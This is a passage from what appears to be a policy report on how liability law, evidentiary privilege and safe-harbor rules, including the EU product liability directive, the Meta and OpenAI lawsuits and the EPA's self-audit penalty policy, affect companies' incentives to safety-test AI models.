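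The court started from a four-part standard. The document must come from a company's critical review of itself, the public must have a strong interest in such information, disclosure must threaten to stop its flow, and the company must have kept it confidential. The court doubted that disclosure would stop routine safety reviews, because companies carry them out to avoid accidents and lawsuits and to protect their reputations. Carmakers had kept testing after the *Grimshaw* award. The court also did not believe that companies usually keep such reviews secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards and hiding it from staff.

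The court also reasoned that it may be unfair to make a company hand over damaging self-assessments that the government forced it to write, but that this concern does not arise with voluntary reviews. If other courts accept this distinction, a law that requires AI testing could give developers a stronger argument for keeping the results secret than they have for tests they choose to run.

The court weighed these weak reasons for secrecy against the claimant's need for the evidence. Safety reviews can show what a company knew, whether it considered a hazard serious and how quickly it responded. A privilege for product safety reviews would make it almost impossible to prove malice and win punitive damages. Plaintiffs suing Meta have since used the company's internal research in a similar way.

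The weakest part of the opinion is the court's claim that fear of lawsuits rarely stops reviews. The court cited no data, and the carmakers' example does not show whether they tested less, avoided certain questions or wrote less down. In the worked example above, a record that added 4 million to the company's liability was enough to stop it from testing. The court was probably right about companies that face frequent accidents and watchful customers, but its reasoning is less convincing when injured people rarely find out what harmed them.

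The court treated investigations after an accident differently. It accepted that fear of disclosure could make them less candid, and it did not object to an earlier decision protecting parts of a railroad's accident report. Somewhat oddly, a company may therefore get more protection for studying an accident than for looking for the danger beforehand. *Dowling* did not end the privilege everywhere. In *Tice v. American Airlines*, an age discrimination case described in Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, a court let the airline withhold consultants' safety reports. But under *Dowling*, a developer should expect a routine pre-deployment evaluation to be available to anyone with a relevant lawsuit.

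### Regulatory approval as a defense

Medical devices are the clearest American example of testing that earns a company a strong legal defense. Before a company can sell a device in the highest-risk class, it usually has to submit studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get its approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the Supreme Court held that this approval bars most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. The Court relied on a federal statute that forbids states from adding to the FDA's requirements for devices.

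The Court also noted how thorough the review was, with the FDA spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The agency spent about 20 hours on devices that only had to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An earlier ruling had left the makers of those devices open to lawsuits. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the shorter review and approved 32 through the longer one. Even a company with full approval can be sued for violating the FDA's requirements.

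The Court reached a different result for drugs a year later in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine had lost a forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court upheld her verdict of more than $6 million. Congress had passed no equivalent of the device statute for drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without first getting the FDA's permission. The Court observed that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than it did, and that lawsuits helped uncover hidden hazards.

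Drug makers kept a narrower defense. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court held that a manufacturer can defeat a claim about a missing warning if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the agency made clear that it would not approve it. This rewards disclosure, because a company that never looked for a danger, or found one and stayed silent, cannot use this defense. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval, when far more people use the drug than took part in the trials. A similar incentive would suit AI models, since developers change them after release and users find new ways to misuse them.

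A 1995 Michigan statute gave drug manufacturers a broader shield. A drug was not defective if the FDA had approved it and the manufacturer sold it with the approved label. The statute made exceptions for manufacturers that bribed officials or withheld required information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that claimants generally could not use those exceptions unless the federal government had found the fraud or bribery. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008. In courts that followed *Garcia*, injured people found it very hard to enforce the requirement that manufacturers be honest with the FDA. Michigan repealed the shield in 2023.

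The statute's effect on drug safety and supply is hard to measure. Drug manufacturers test for a national market, so one state's law gives them little reason to change their trials. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (2014), a working paper by Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, makes this point. It also finds that doctors prescribed more drugs when states made manufacturers more liable, apparently because the doctors' own share of the liability fell.

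In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2009), Philipson, Sun and Goldman studied a federal program that sharply reduced vaccine makers' liability in 1988 and compensated injured people from a fund. They found that vaccine prices fell without a detectable loss of safety. Vaccines already had to pass demanding federal review, so the study supports a liability shield only where a regulator enforces much of the safety that lawsuits otherwise would. It provides little evidence about a shield for tests that companies design themselves.

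### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to private property or data. In the hospital example, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for physical harm even without fault, but not for money the agent loses for customers.

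The directive makes test results easier for claimants to obtain. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, but confidentiality alone does not excuse a company from disclosure. According to the preamble, a company may also have to compile new documents from the information it holds (Council of the European Union, 2024).

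A company that withholds the evidence is worse off still, because the court then presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the harm, as can happen with complex technology, the court presumes the defect or link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant need not explain how an AI system works to use this presumption. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good testing record would be one way to do so.

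The directive's development-risk defense is a strict version of the state-of-the-art defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew, so a developer cannot use its own failure to look for the defect as a defense. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which gives a developer that can still update its model a reason to follow new research on attacks and rerun its tests. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defense, or remove it for particular kinds of products.

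A European country could not easily add a safe harbor for testing to these rules. The directive forbids national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to injured people, and the preamble gives financial caps as an example. A developer can reduce its liability by testing only if the tests help it prevent harm or prove its case.

The directive may still not cover harm from a model that escapes during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over responsibility for such harm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports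 that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one of the Greens wanted them to cover testing and development. A leading center-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook.

### Model bills for American states

U.S. courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's pre-deployment testing was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence.

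Under the bill, good testing includes evaluations of a model's capacity to cause death or disrupt critical infrastructure, new tests after a significant change to the model, and red teaming by people with enough time, access and independence. Developers would also have to document any decision to release a model despite known risks. A similar rule would have required Ford's managers to record the sort of decision that the claimants in *Grimshaw* pieced together from witnesses and reports.

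Under the bill, testing would count in the developer's favor without guaranteeing protection. A developer could not defeat a claim merely by following a regulation or voluntary standard, or by matching the state of the art if its practices fell short of those the bill describes. This resembles the *Restatement* rule on compliance, and it gives a developer little reason to run a token test, since the claimant could attack the quality of the test in court. The drawback is that a developer could not know in advance whether a jury would find its testing adequate.

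The bill also addresses Wagner's problem. A developer would have to keep its test results and other safety records for at least six years after release. If it failed to produce them, the court could infer that the missing records would have hurt its case. That should apply both to a developer that destroyed its results and to one that never ran the tests. But the court would not have to draw this inference, and the claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

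*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarizes the companion bill, which gives no legal credit for testing. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Claimants would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute expects the threat of liability to make developers improve safety before release. This is Shavell's argument for strict liability, which is weakest when the damages exceed what a developer can pay.

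## Internal safety research as evidence in lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, employs researchers who survey users about how its products affect them. Plaintiffs have used their reports as evidence, much as earlier plaintiffs used Ford's crash tests. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. State attorneys general, school districts and families later sued, and in October 2022 the federal courts began combining their cases. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, instead accuse it of testing too little.

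### What the juries saw and decided

Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026. In one case, New Mexico had sued under its consumer protection law. Federal law shields platforms from liability for hosting what users post, so the state targeted how Meta itself designed and ran its products, as the New Mexico Department of Justice explained in a later briefing. CBS News reported that jurors spent nearly seven weeks examining internal correspondence and reports on child safety and hearing from executives, engineers and former employees turned whistleblowers.

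The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden its knowledge that adults were sexually exploiting children on its platforms (Newsday, 2026). It counted 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In August, after a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance. The remedies include a $567 million fund that Meta must establish (Hendrix, 2026).

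The other verdict came a day after New Mexico's, in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that Meta and YouTube had deliberately made their products addictive and knew they were harming young people. The companies answered that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems. Jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation for the companies' failure to warn of the risks, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

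The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* quotes two of the Meta documents that KGM's lawyers showed the jury. According to one, the company had to bring teenagers in "as tweens" to win them over. According to the other, Instagram was four times as likely as rival apps to retain 11-year-old users, although its minimum age is 13. Both documents concern growth, so a safe harbor for safety research would not have covered them. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors in the two cases also reviewed staff studies and surveys. Juries do not explain which exhibits persuaded them, so the safety research's influence on either verdict is unknown.

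A third trial, brought against Meta by four states, began in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and ended without a verdict when the company settled with 52 attorneys general about a week later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

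### What former researchers told the Senate

Six current and former Meta employees gave information to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing in September 2025, and two of them, who had both worked on virtual reality, testified. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, wrote that her work leading research on youth safety had convinced her that Meta was not interested in prioritizing safety. According to KTNV's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, they said that lawyers monitored researchers and that staff edited or destroyed reports. Savage said the company had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

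The Washington Post, which reviewed documents from the group, reported that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive topics about six weeks after Haugen's leak. To reduce the risk, the company suggested that researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta called the group's account a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

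No court has adopted the two researchers' testimony as fact, and judges have doubted how far it applies to Instagram and Facebook. The Los Angeles judge restricted what Sattizahn could say, and the federal judge in Oakland questioned whether research on virtual reality was relevant to a social media case.

### The fight over the lawyers' advice

Better evidence comes from four documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, that Meta gave the District of Columbia during a lawsuit and then tried to take back. In them, written after the federal litigation had begun, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams described the documents in the D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, the lawyers advised removing research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because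 government investigators could use it. The third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers were seeing. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

Attorney-client privilege normally keeps legal advice out of court. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses that protection by using the advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, similar misconduct. Williams applied the exception because the advice seemed designed to obscure Meta's liability in lawsuits already under way. She found only probable cause and expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm,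 judge rules*.

In January 2026, two California judges sided with Meta over the same four documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, sets out their reasoning. The federal judge had sworn statements from employees that they had not destroyed evidence, and noted that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Los Angeles judge held that advice about the direction of future research, or whether to publish it, is privileged as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July, the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's ruling, but it decided only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which is a weaker finding than that her ruling was correct.

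Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the Oakland trial, took a different approach. On August 21, 2026, she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and so are not privileged, though she protected one document that contained only a legal opinion. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her example, in which a researcher writes a report, a lawyer gives privileged advice to change it, and the company publishes a revised version. The advice stays secret, but the researcher can generally testify about what was in the original report.

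These rulings give companies an incentive to cancel safety studies. Privilege can cover legal advice about a study but not its findings, so plaintiffs can obtain the findings of a completed study. If a lawyer persuades the company to cancel the study, there are no findings to hand over, and under the Los Angeles ruling the advice stays secret too. Plaintiffs can tell the jury that the company never did the research, but they can't show what it would have found. Gonzalez Rogers's approach would expose more of these conversations between companies and their lawyers, which would make it riskier for lawyers to steer research but would not reduce the legal risk of doing the research.

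### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, on May 13, 2024, ahead of a Google launch. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

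The Washington Post reported the claim about the week in July 2024, before the lawsuit, relying largely on unnamed employees. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company had not cut corners on safety.

The Raines also criticize OpenAI's testing. They allege that it checked the model's responses to single prompts about self-harm, although people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgment does not establish that the company could have found the weakness before release, or that testing longer conversations would have saved Adam.

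In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had violated the terms of use, that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. If a jury accepted that ChatGPT did not cause the death, it would not need to decide whether a week of testing was enough.

Seven more suits that month repeated the allegation about the shortened testing. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the same month, alleging that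 ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The October suits are less than two months old, so document discovery in them has probably produced little about OpenAI's testing.

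### Whether lawsuits teach companies not to look

The four Meta documents are the most direct support for the claim that lawsuits suppress research. Researchers wrote them at the time, for each other, and named litigation as the reason for blocking or redesigning studies. The Chamber of Commerce's brief unintentionally supports the same claim by defending the lawyers' advice as routine and citing an article for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. If the brief is right, many other companies get similar advice.

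However, most of the advice the brief describes is about wording. A researcher who takes the word "negligence" out of a report can still get the flaw it describes fixed. Blocking a study is much worse, because nobody learns of the flaws it would have found.

Meta also faced pressure from the press and Congress. The change in research rules that the Post described followed a leak to the press, and a legal safe harbor would not have spared the company the headlines or the congressional hearings. Meta had also stopped at least one awkward line of research before Haugen's leak and the wave of lawsuits that followed. According to a court filing by school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, people in a 2020 project who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The school districts allege that Meta shelved the work because of the results, while Meta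 says the method was flawed.

There is also evidence that companies continue to research the safety of their products. Meta's figure of nearly 180 approved studies is weak evidence because it does not show what the researchers were allowed to ask or how much lawyers changed the studies. OpenAI's conduct is stronger evidence. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. Any later plaintiff can cite the figure to show that OpenAI could foresee the danger. The company published it alongside results showing that a newer model handled such conversations better, so it may have judged that showing an improvement would help it more than staying silent.

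The OpenAI suits also show that a company cannot count on avoiding lawsuits by testing less. But the Raines could describe the one-week test only because employees had talked to a reporter. It is much harder to accuse a company of quietly omitting a test.

This evidence suggests that exposure led Meta to give lawyers more control over what researchers wrote and, in some cases, what they studied. It does not show that technology companies now do less safety research overall. A better test would compare the number and subjects of studies before and after the 2026 verdicts, including at similar companies that nobody sued.

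### What a safe harbor would have changed

An audit privilege would have kept Meta's safety studies from the juries in both the New Mexico and KGM cases. It would have weakened New Mexico's case more, because a claim of concealment depends on comparing what a company knew with what it told the public. KGM's lawyers would still have had the documents about attracting children. Meta's lawyers would have had less reason to block research, so the company might have done more of it, but parents and regulators would have had no better access to the results.

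Under a rule that protects a company only for flaws it finds, reports and fixes, Meta would have gained nothing from the studies it kept to itself. If it had reported its findings and changed its products, a waiver like the one in the worked example might have spared it the $2.1 million in punitive damages in Los Angeles, but not its share of the compensation. The $375 million in New Mexico would have mattered far more, because the jury there found willful violations.

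The repairs would have cost Meta revenue, because it earns money from the time people spend on its apps. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes the changes Meta accepted in the August settlement, which include a daily time limit and an overnight lockout for teenagers. Before 2026, Meta had little reason to expect damages large enough to justify giving up that time, and a waiver could not have given it such a reason.

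The settlement also provides the outside check that such a rule would need. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, staff and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. The term is five years, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public may never learn whether the changes worked.

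In *Raine*, a privilege could have covered the test results from the disputed week and perhaps the staff's objections to the schedule. OpenAI might also have revealed its reassuring tests and withheld the rest. Courts already restrict that tactic for legal advice, where a party that discloses part of a privileged communication to gain an advantage in a lawsuit can lose the privilege over the rest. A statute protecting test results would need a similar rule.

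A rule that protects developers who find, report and fix a flaw would not have protected OpenAI from the Raines' claim if, as they allege, a rushed test missed the weakness in long conversations. OpenAI could have qualified for protection by testing more, but it might have lost its lead over Google, and a waiver of some future damages probably would not have made up for that. The rule would also have to define what counts as a fix, since a developer can make safeguards more reliable in long conversations without making them perfect.

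Neither rule would help much in the Florida case if the dispute is over what OpenAI knew about the gunman, because testing before release can't reveal an individual user's plans. But testing can show whether a model encourages users who talk about violence, and a find-report-fix rule could reward a developer that tests for that behavior and corrects it.

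## The US environmental agency's policy for companies that audit themselves

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began offering lower fines to companies that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. Companies had demanded protection from penalties like those Colorado sought from Coors, and several states had started passing laws that kept audits secret. EPA opposed this secrecy and offered leniency instead. Its Audit Policy is one of the few safe harbors for self-testing that researchers have studied with data on thousands of violations.

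### What a company has to do

EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a revision of the original policy, sets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
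4. It did so before an inspection began, an outsider complained, a whistleblower reported the violation or EPA was about to find it anyway.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days of discovery and repaired any harm. It can have longer if it notifies EPA before the 60 days are up.
6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
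8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger or breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated with EPA and did not hide or destroy evidence.

The 21-day disclosure period starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by failing to investigate a suspicion. If it is unsure whether a violation occurred, EPA advises it to disclose and let the regulator decide.

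The policy gives credit only for violations a company discovers voluntarily, so a factory gets none for a violation that shows up on a monitor its permit requires. An AI law with the same condition would reward only tests beyond the legal minimum, where a developer most needs an incentive.

The policy's exclusion of violations that cause serious harm is harder to defend as a way to encourage companies to look for problems, because it denies leniency for the findings that matter most. A release of pollution does not automatically disqualify a company, and by 2000 EPA had never refused leniency because of serious harm or danger. But a company that has just found a bad leak cannot be sure that EPA will treat it the same way.

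### How the penalty falls

EPA divides a fine into two parts. One equals the money the company saved or gained by breaking the rule. The other, the gravity-based part, is added as punishment. A company that meets all of the policy's nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based part. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery, EPA cuts that part by 75%.

EPA can still collect a company's economic gain from a violation, although it may waive an insignificant amount. EPA says that companies that delay spending on compliance should pay for the delay, much as late taxpayers pay interest, and that they should not be able to undercut competitors that obeyed the law. Without this rule, a company could also break the law deliberately, confess, and keep the money it saved.

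Suppose a chemical plant has saved $24,000 by skipping the monthly leak checks that the law requires on its storage tanks. The gravity-based part of the fine would be $100,000. The plant discovers the problem in an audit on March 1. It has until March 22 to write to EPA and until April 30 to restart the checks and certify that it has done so. If it meets both deadlines, no tank has leaked, its record is clean and no inspector is on the way, it pays only the $24,000.

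| How the violation comes to light | Gravity-based part | Economic gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector finds it first | $100,000 | $24,000 | $124,000 |
| A manager notices it by chance, and the plant meets the other eight conditions | $25,000 | $24,000 | $49,000 |
| An audit finds it, and the plant meets all nine conditions | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

If a technician had noticed the missing checks on February 1 and told nobody, the deadline would have passed a week before the audit. The plant would then have to persuade EPA to accept a late disclosure, which the agency does only in exceptional cases.

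EPA also generally refrains from recommending criminal prosecution of a company that meets all the policy's other conditions, whether or not it meets the one requiring systematic discovery. EPA can still recommend charges against individuals, and the Justice Department makes the final decision on whether to prosecute. EPA does not routinely ask for audit reports to start investigations, but it can demand relevant records if it has independent reason to suspect a violation.

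The protection has two large gaps. The policy is only guidance, so a company can't go to court to enforce it. People harmed by a violation can still sue, and they may learn of the violation from the company's disclosure because EPA publishes the settlements. A similar policy would be of little use to an AI developer that mainly fears lawsuits.

### The disclosure portal and current practice

Since December 2015, companies have had to use a website called eDisclosure to disclose most civil violations. The EPA introduced the site to resolve routine cases quickly (EPA, 2015). Companies disclosing possible crimes still contact the agency directly, as do new owners of a facility, who get more generous terms.

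EPA's disclosure portal sorts disclosures into two categories. Companies with routine violations of chemical reporting rules can get an automatic decision. For most other violations, EPA acknowledges the disclosure but doesn't decide whether the company qualifies unless the agency later considers a penalty. In both cases, the company itself certifies that it has corrected the violation.

EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, saw a risk that reports of serious problems would go unread. According to National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update*, the inspector general recommended national guidance on screening the submissions for significant concerns, and EPA agreed to produce it by September 2023. A portal for AI test results would need similar screening to make sure the regulator reads reports of serious problems.

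According to an undated article in the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organizations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since the policy began, and over 2,000 disclosures have come through the portal. By October 1999, EPA had counted 670 organizations and 2,700 facilities. Even the later facility total is small compared with the roughly 1.1 million facilities EPA regulated in 2002.

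The nine conditions were still in place in August 2025, when the lawyers D'Angelo and Green (2025) wrote in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* that they expected EPA to rely more on cooperation and self-disclosure and less on aggressive enforcement. They advised companies to consider having lawyers manage their audits to keep the findings confidential, and to be "strategic" about which problems to disclose and which simply to correct. A company that follows this advice may still fix every problem it finds, but its disclosures will not show EPA everything the audit found.

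### Mostly paperwork

The number of disclosures impressed EPA, which reported in 2000 that the policy was working well. In its survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, instead examined how serious the disclosed violations were. They coded EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations, and compared these violations with those EPA had found through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

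Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed, but 17% of those EPA found itself. Failure to notify authorities about hazardous chemicals on site accounted for 58% of disclosed violations but was rare among those EPA found. Companies almost never disclosed discharging pollutants into water without permission, the most common violation in EPA's own administrative cases.

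Reporting failures can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know what a burning warehouse contains, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines before any reduction. The average fine per violation was $5,674 for disclosed cases, $17,800 for ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 for cases that went to court. Disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even within a single law. For hazardous waste, the average was $468 for disclosed violations and $20,537 for those in ordinary administrative cases.

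Reporting failures still dominated when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, which prevents a few huge cases from distorting the figures. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed that it had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, which EPA counted as 511 violations.

GTE's case also suggests why, since its economic gain was $52,264 while the gravity-based part of its fine, which EPA waived, was $2.38 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a company considering only fines gains by disclosing when the gravity-based share of the fine exceeds the chance that EPA would never find the violation. The plant that skipped its leak checks gains by disclosing if it thinks EPA has more than about a 19% chance of finding out. If it had instead saved $300,000 by not installing pollution controls, with the same $100,000 gravity-based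 part, it would gain only if that chance exceeded 75%. Installing the controls would cost money too, so disclosure is even less attractive than the formula implies.

Letting regulators collect the economic gain under a safe harbor keeps companies from profiting by breaking the law, but it also gives the companies that profited most the least reason to disclose. For an AI developer, that gain might be months of sales from a model released before its safeguards were ready.

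Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations. Paperwork failures may be cheaper to find, and a company that admits to illegal emissions may invite private lawsuits. Some companies may also have disclosed small violations as a distraction, which the two had warned about in 2000. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

Selection is the main problem in interpreting all the research on the policy. Companies choose whether to disclose, and those that do may be larger, better run or more closely watched than the rest. Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted to know what companies chose to disclose, so selection was what they were studying, but they could not see what companies found and kept quiet. A company that quietly repaired a dangerous leak would be a success for self-auditing, yet it would not appear in their data. Their study is therefore strong evidence that companies disclosed few serious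 violations to EPA under the policy, but much weaker evidence that audits found few.

### Whether companies disclose because they fear inspectors

In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said they did so partly to find violations before inspectors did. More than half of respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. EPA cited both results in support of its policy, but companies stood to benefit from giving the second answer.

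Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested how enforcement affected disclosure by combining records of Audit Policy disclosures with data on inspections, other enforcement, state laws and the facilities. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently subjected them to one of several enforcement measures. Immunity under state law also made disclosure more likely.

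A facility with many violations attracts more inspectors and has more to disclose, so inspections and disclosures could rise together even if neither caused the other. Short and Toffel reduced this problem by looking at enforcement that came before disclosure and accounting for differences between facilities. They could not observe violations that nobody reported or detected, so some of the problem remains.

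Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Those that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose violations, and those that regulators had not inspected at all in that period were less likely to.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use the policy but that regulators had caught breaking the law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. However, regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, and the comparison leaves out companies that regulators were not monitoring. It is therefore poorly suited to showing whether inspections lead companies to disclose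 violations.

D'Angelo and Green argue instead that lighter enforcement under earlier administrations made companies more willing to examine themselves and report their violations. They give no figures, and their firm sells help with audits and disclosures. They may be partly right, since a company that expects a harsh response could keep quiet even if it fears inspections. But on balance, the data support the view that a real chance of getting caught encourages disclosure. The worked example above gave the same result for lawsuits.

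### Fewer inspections afterward

Companies that disclose violations may face fewer inspections, a benefit the policy does not promise. Stafford examined about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, of which 325 had disclosed a violation in 2001, and estimated how disclosure affected the chance of an inspection in 2002. For a typical facility, disclosure lowered the estimated chance from 1.87% to 0.04%. Averaged over all facilities, the estimated reduction was about four-fifths.

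Disclosing a violation reduced the chance of an inspection most for facilities with a poor record. A typical facility in this group had a 15.33% chance of being inspected if it did not disclose and less than a 0.1% chance if it did. A company could exploit this by disclosing a minor violation, such as a missing form, and then committing a worse one while an inspection was unlikely. Stafford shows that this opportunity existed, but not that companies used it.

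To account for selection, Stafford estimated the decision to disclose and the decision to inspect together. This requires a variable that affects disclosure without directly affecting inspections. Stafford used state laws that waive civil penalties for disclosed violations, reasoning that they encourage disclosure but give inspectors no reason to change which facilities they inspect. The method fails if states that pass such laws also direct their inspectors differently in ways the data do not capture.

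Stafford's separate analysis of the roughly 35,000 facilities that generated the most waste also gives reason for caution about the size of the effect. Among these facilities, the immunity laws no longer clearly predicted disclosure, and the estimated effect on inspections was less certain, though still large and in the same direction. Disclosure was also so rare, at about 5 in 10,000 facilities, that strategic confessions could not have undermined enforcement as a whole. They would matter more in an industry with only a handful of companies, such as frontier AI development.

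### Whether the companies that disclose later behave better

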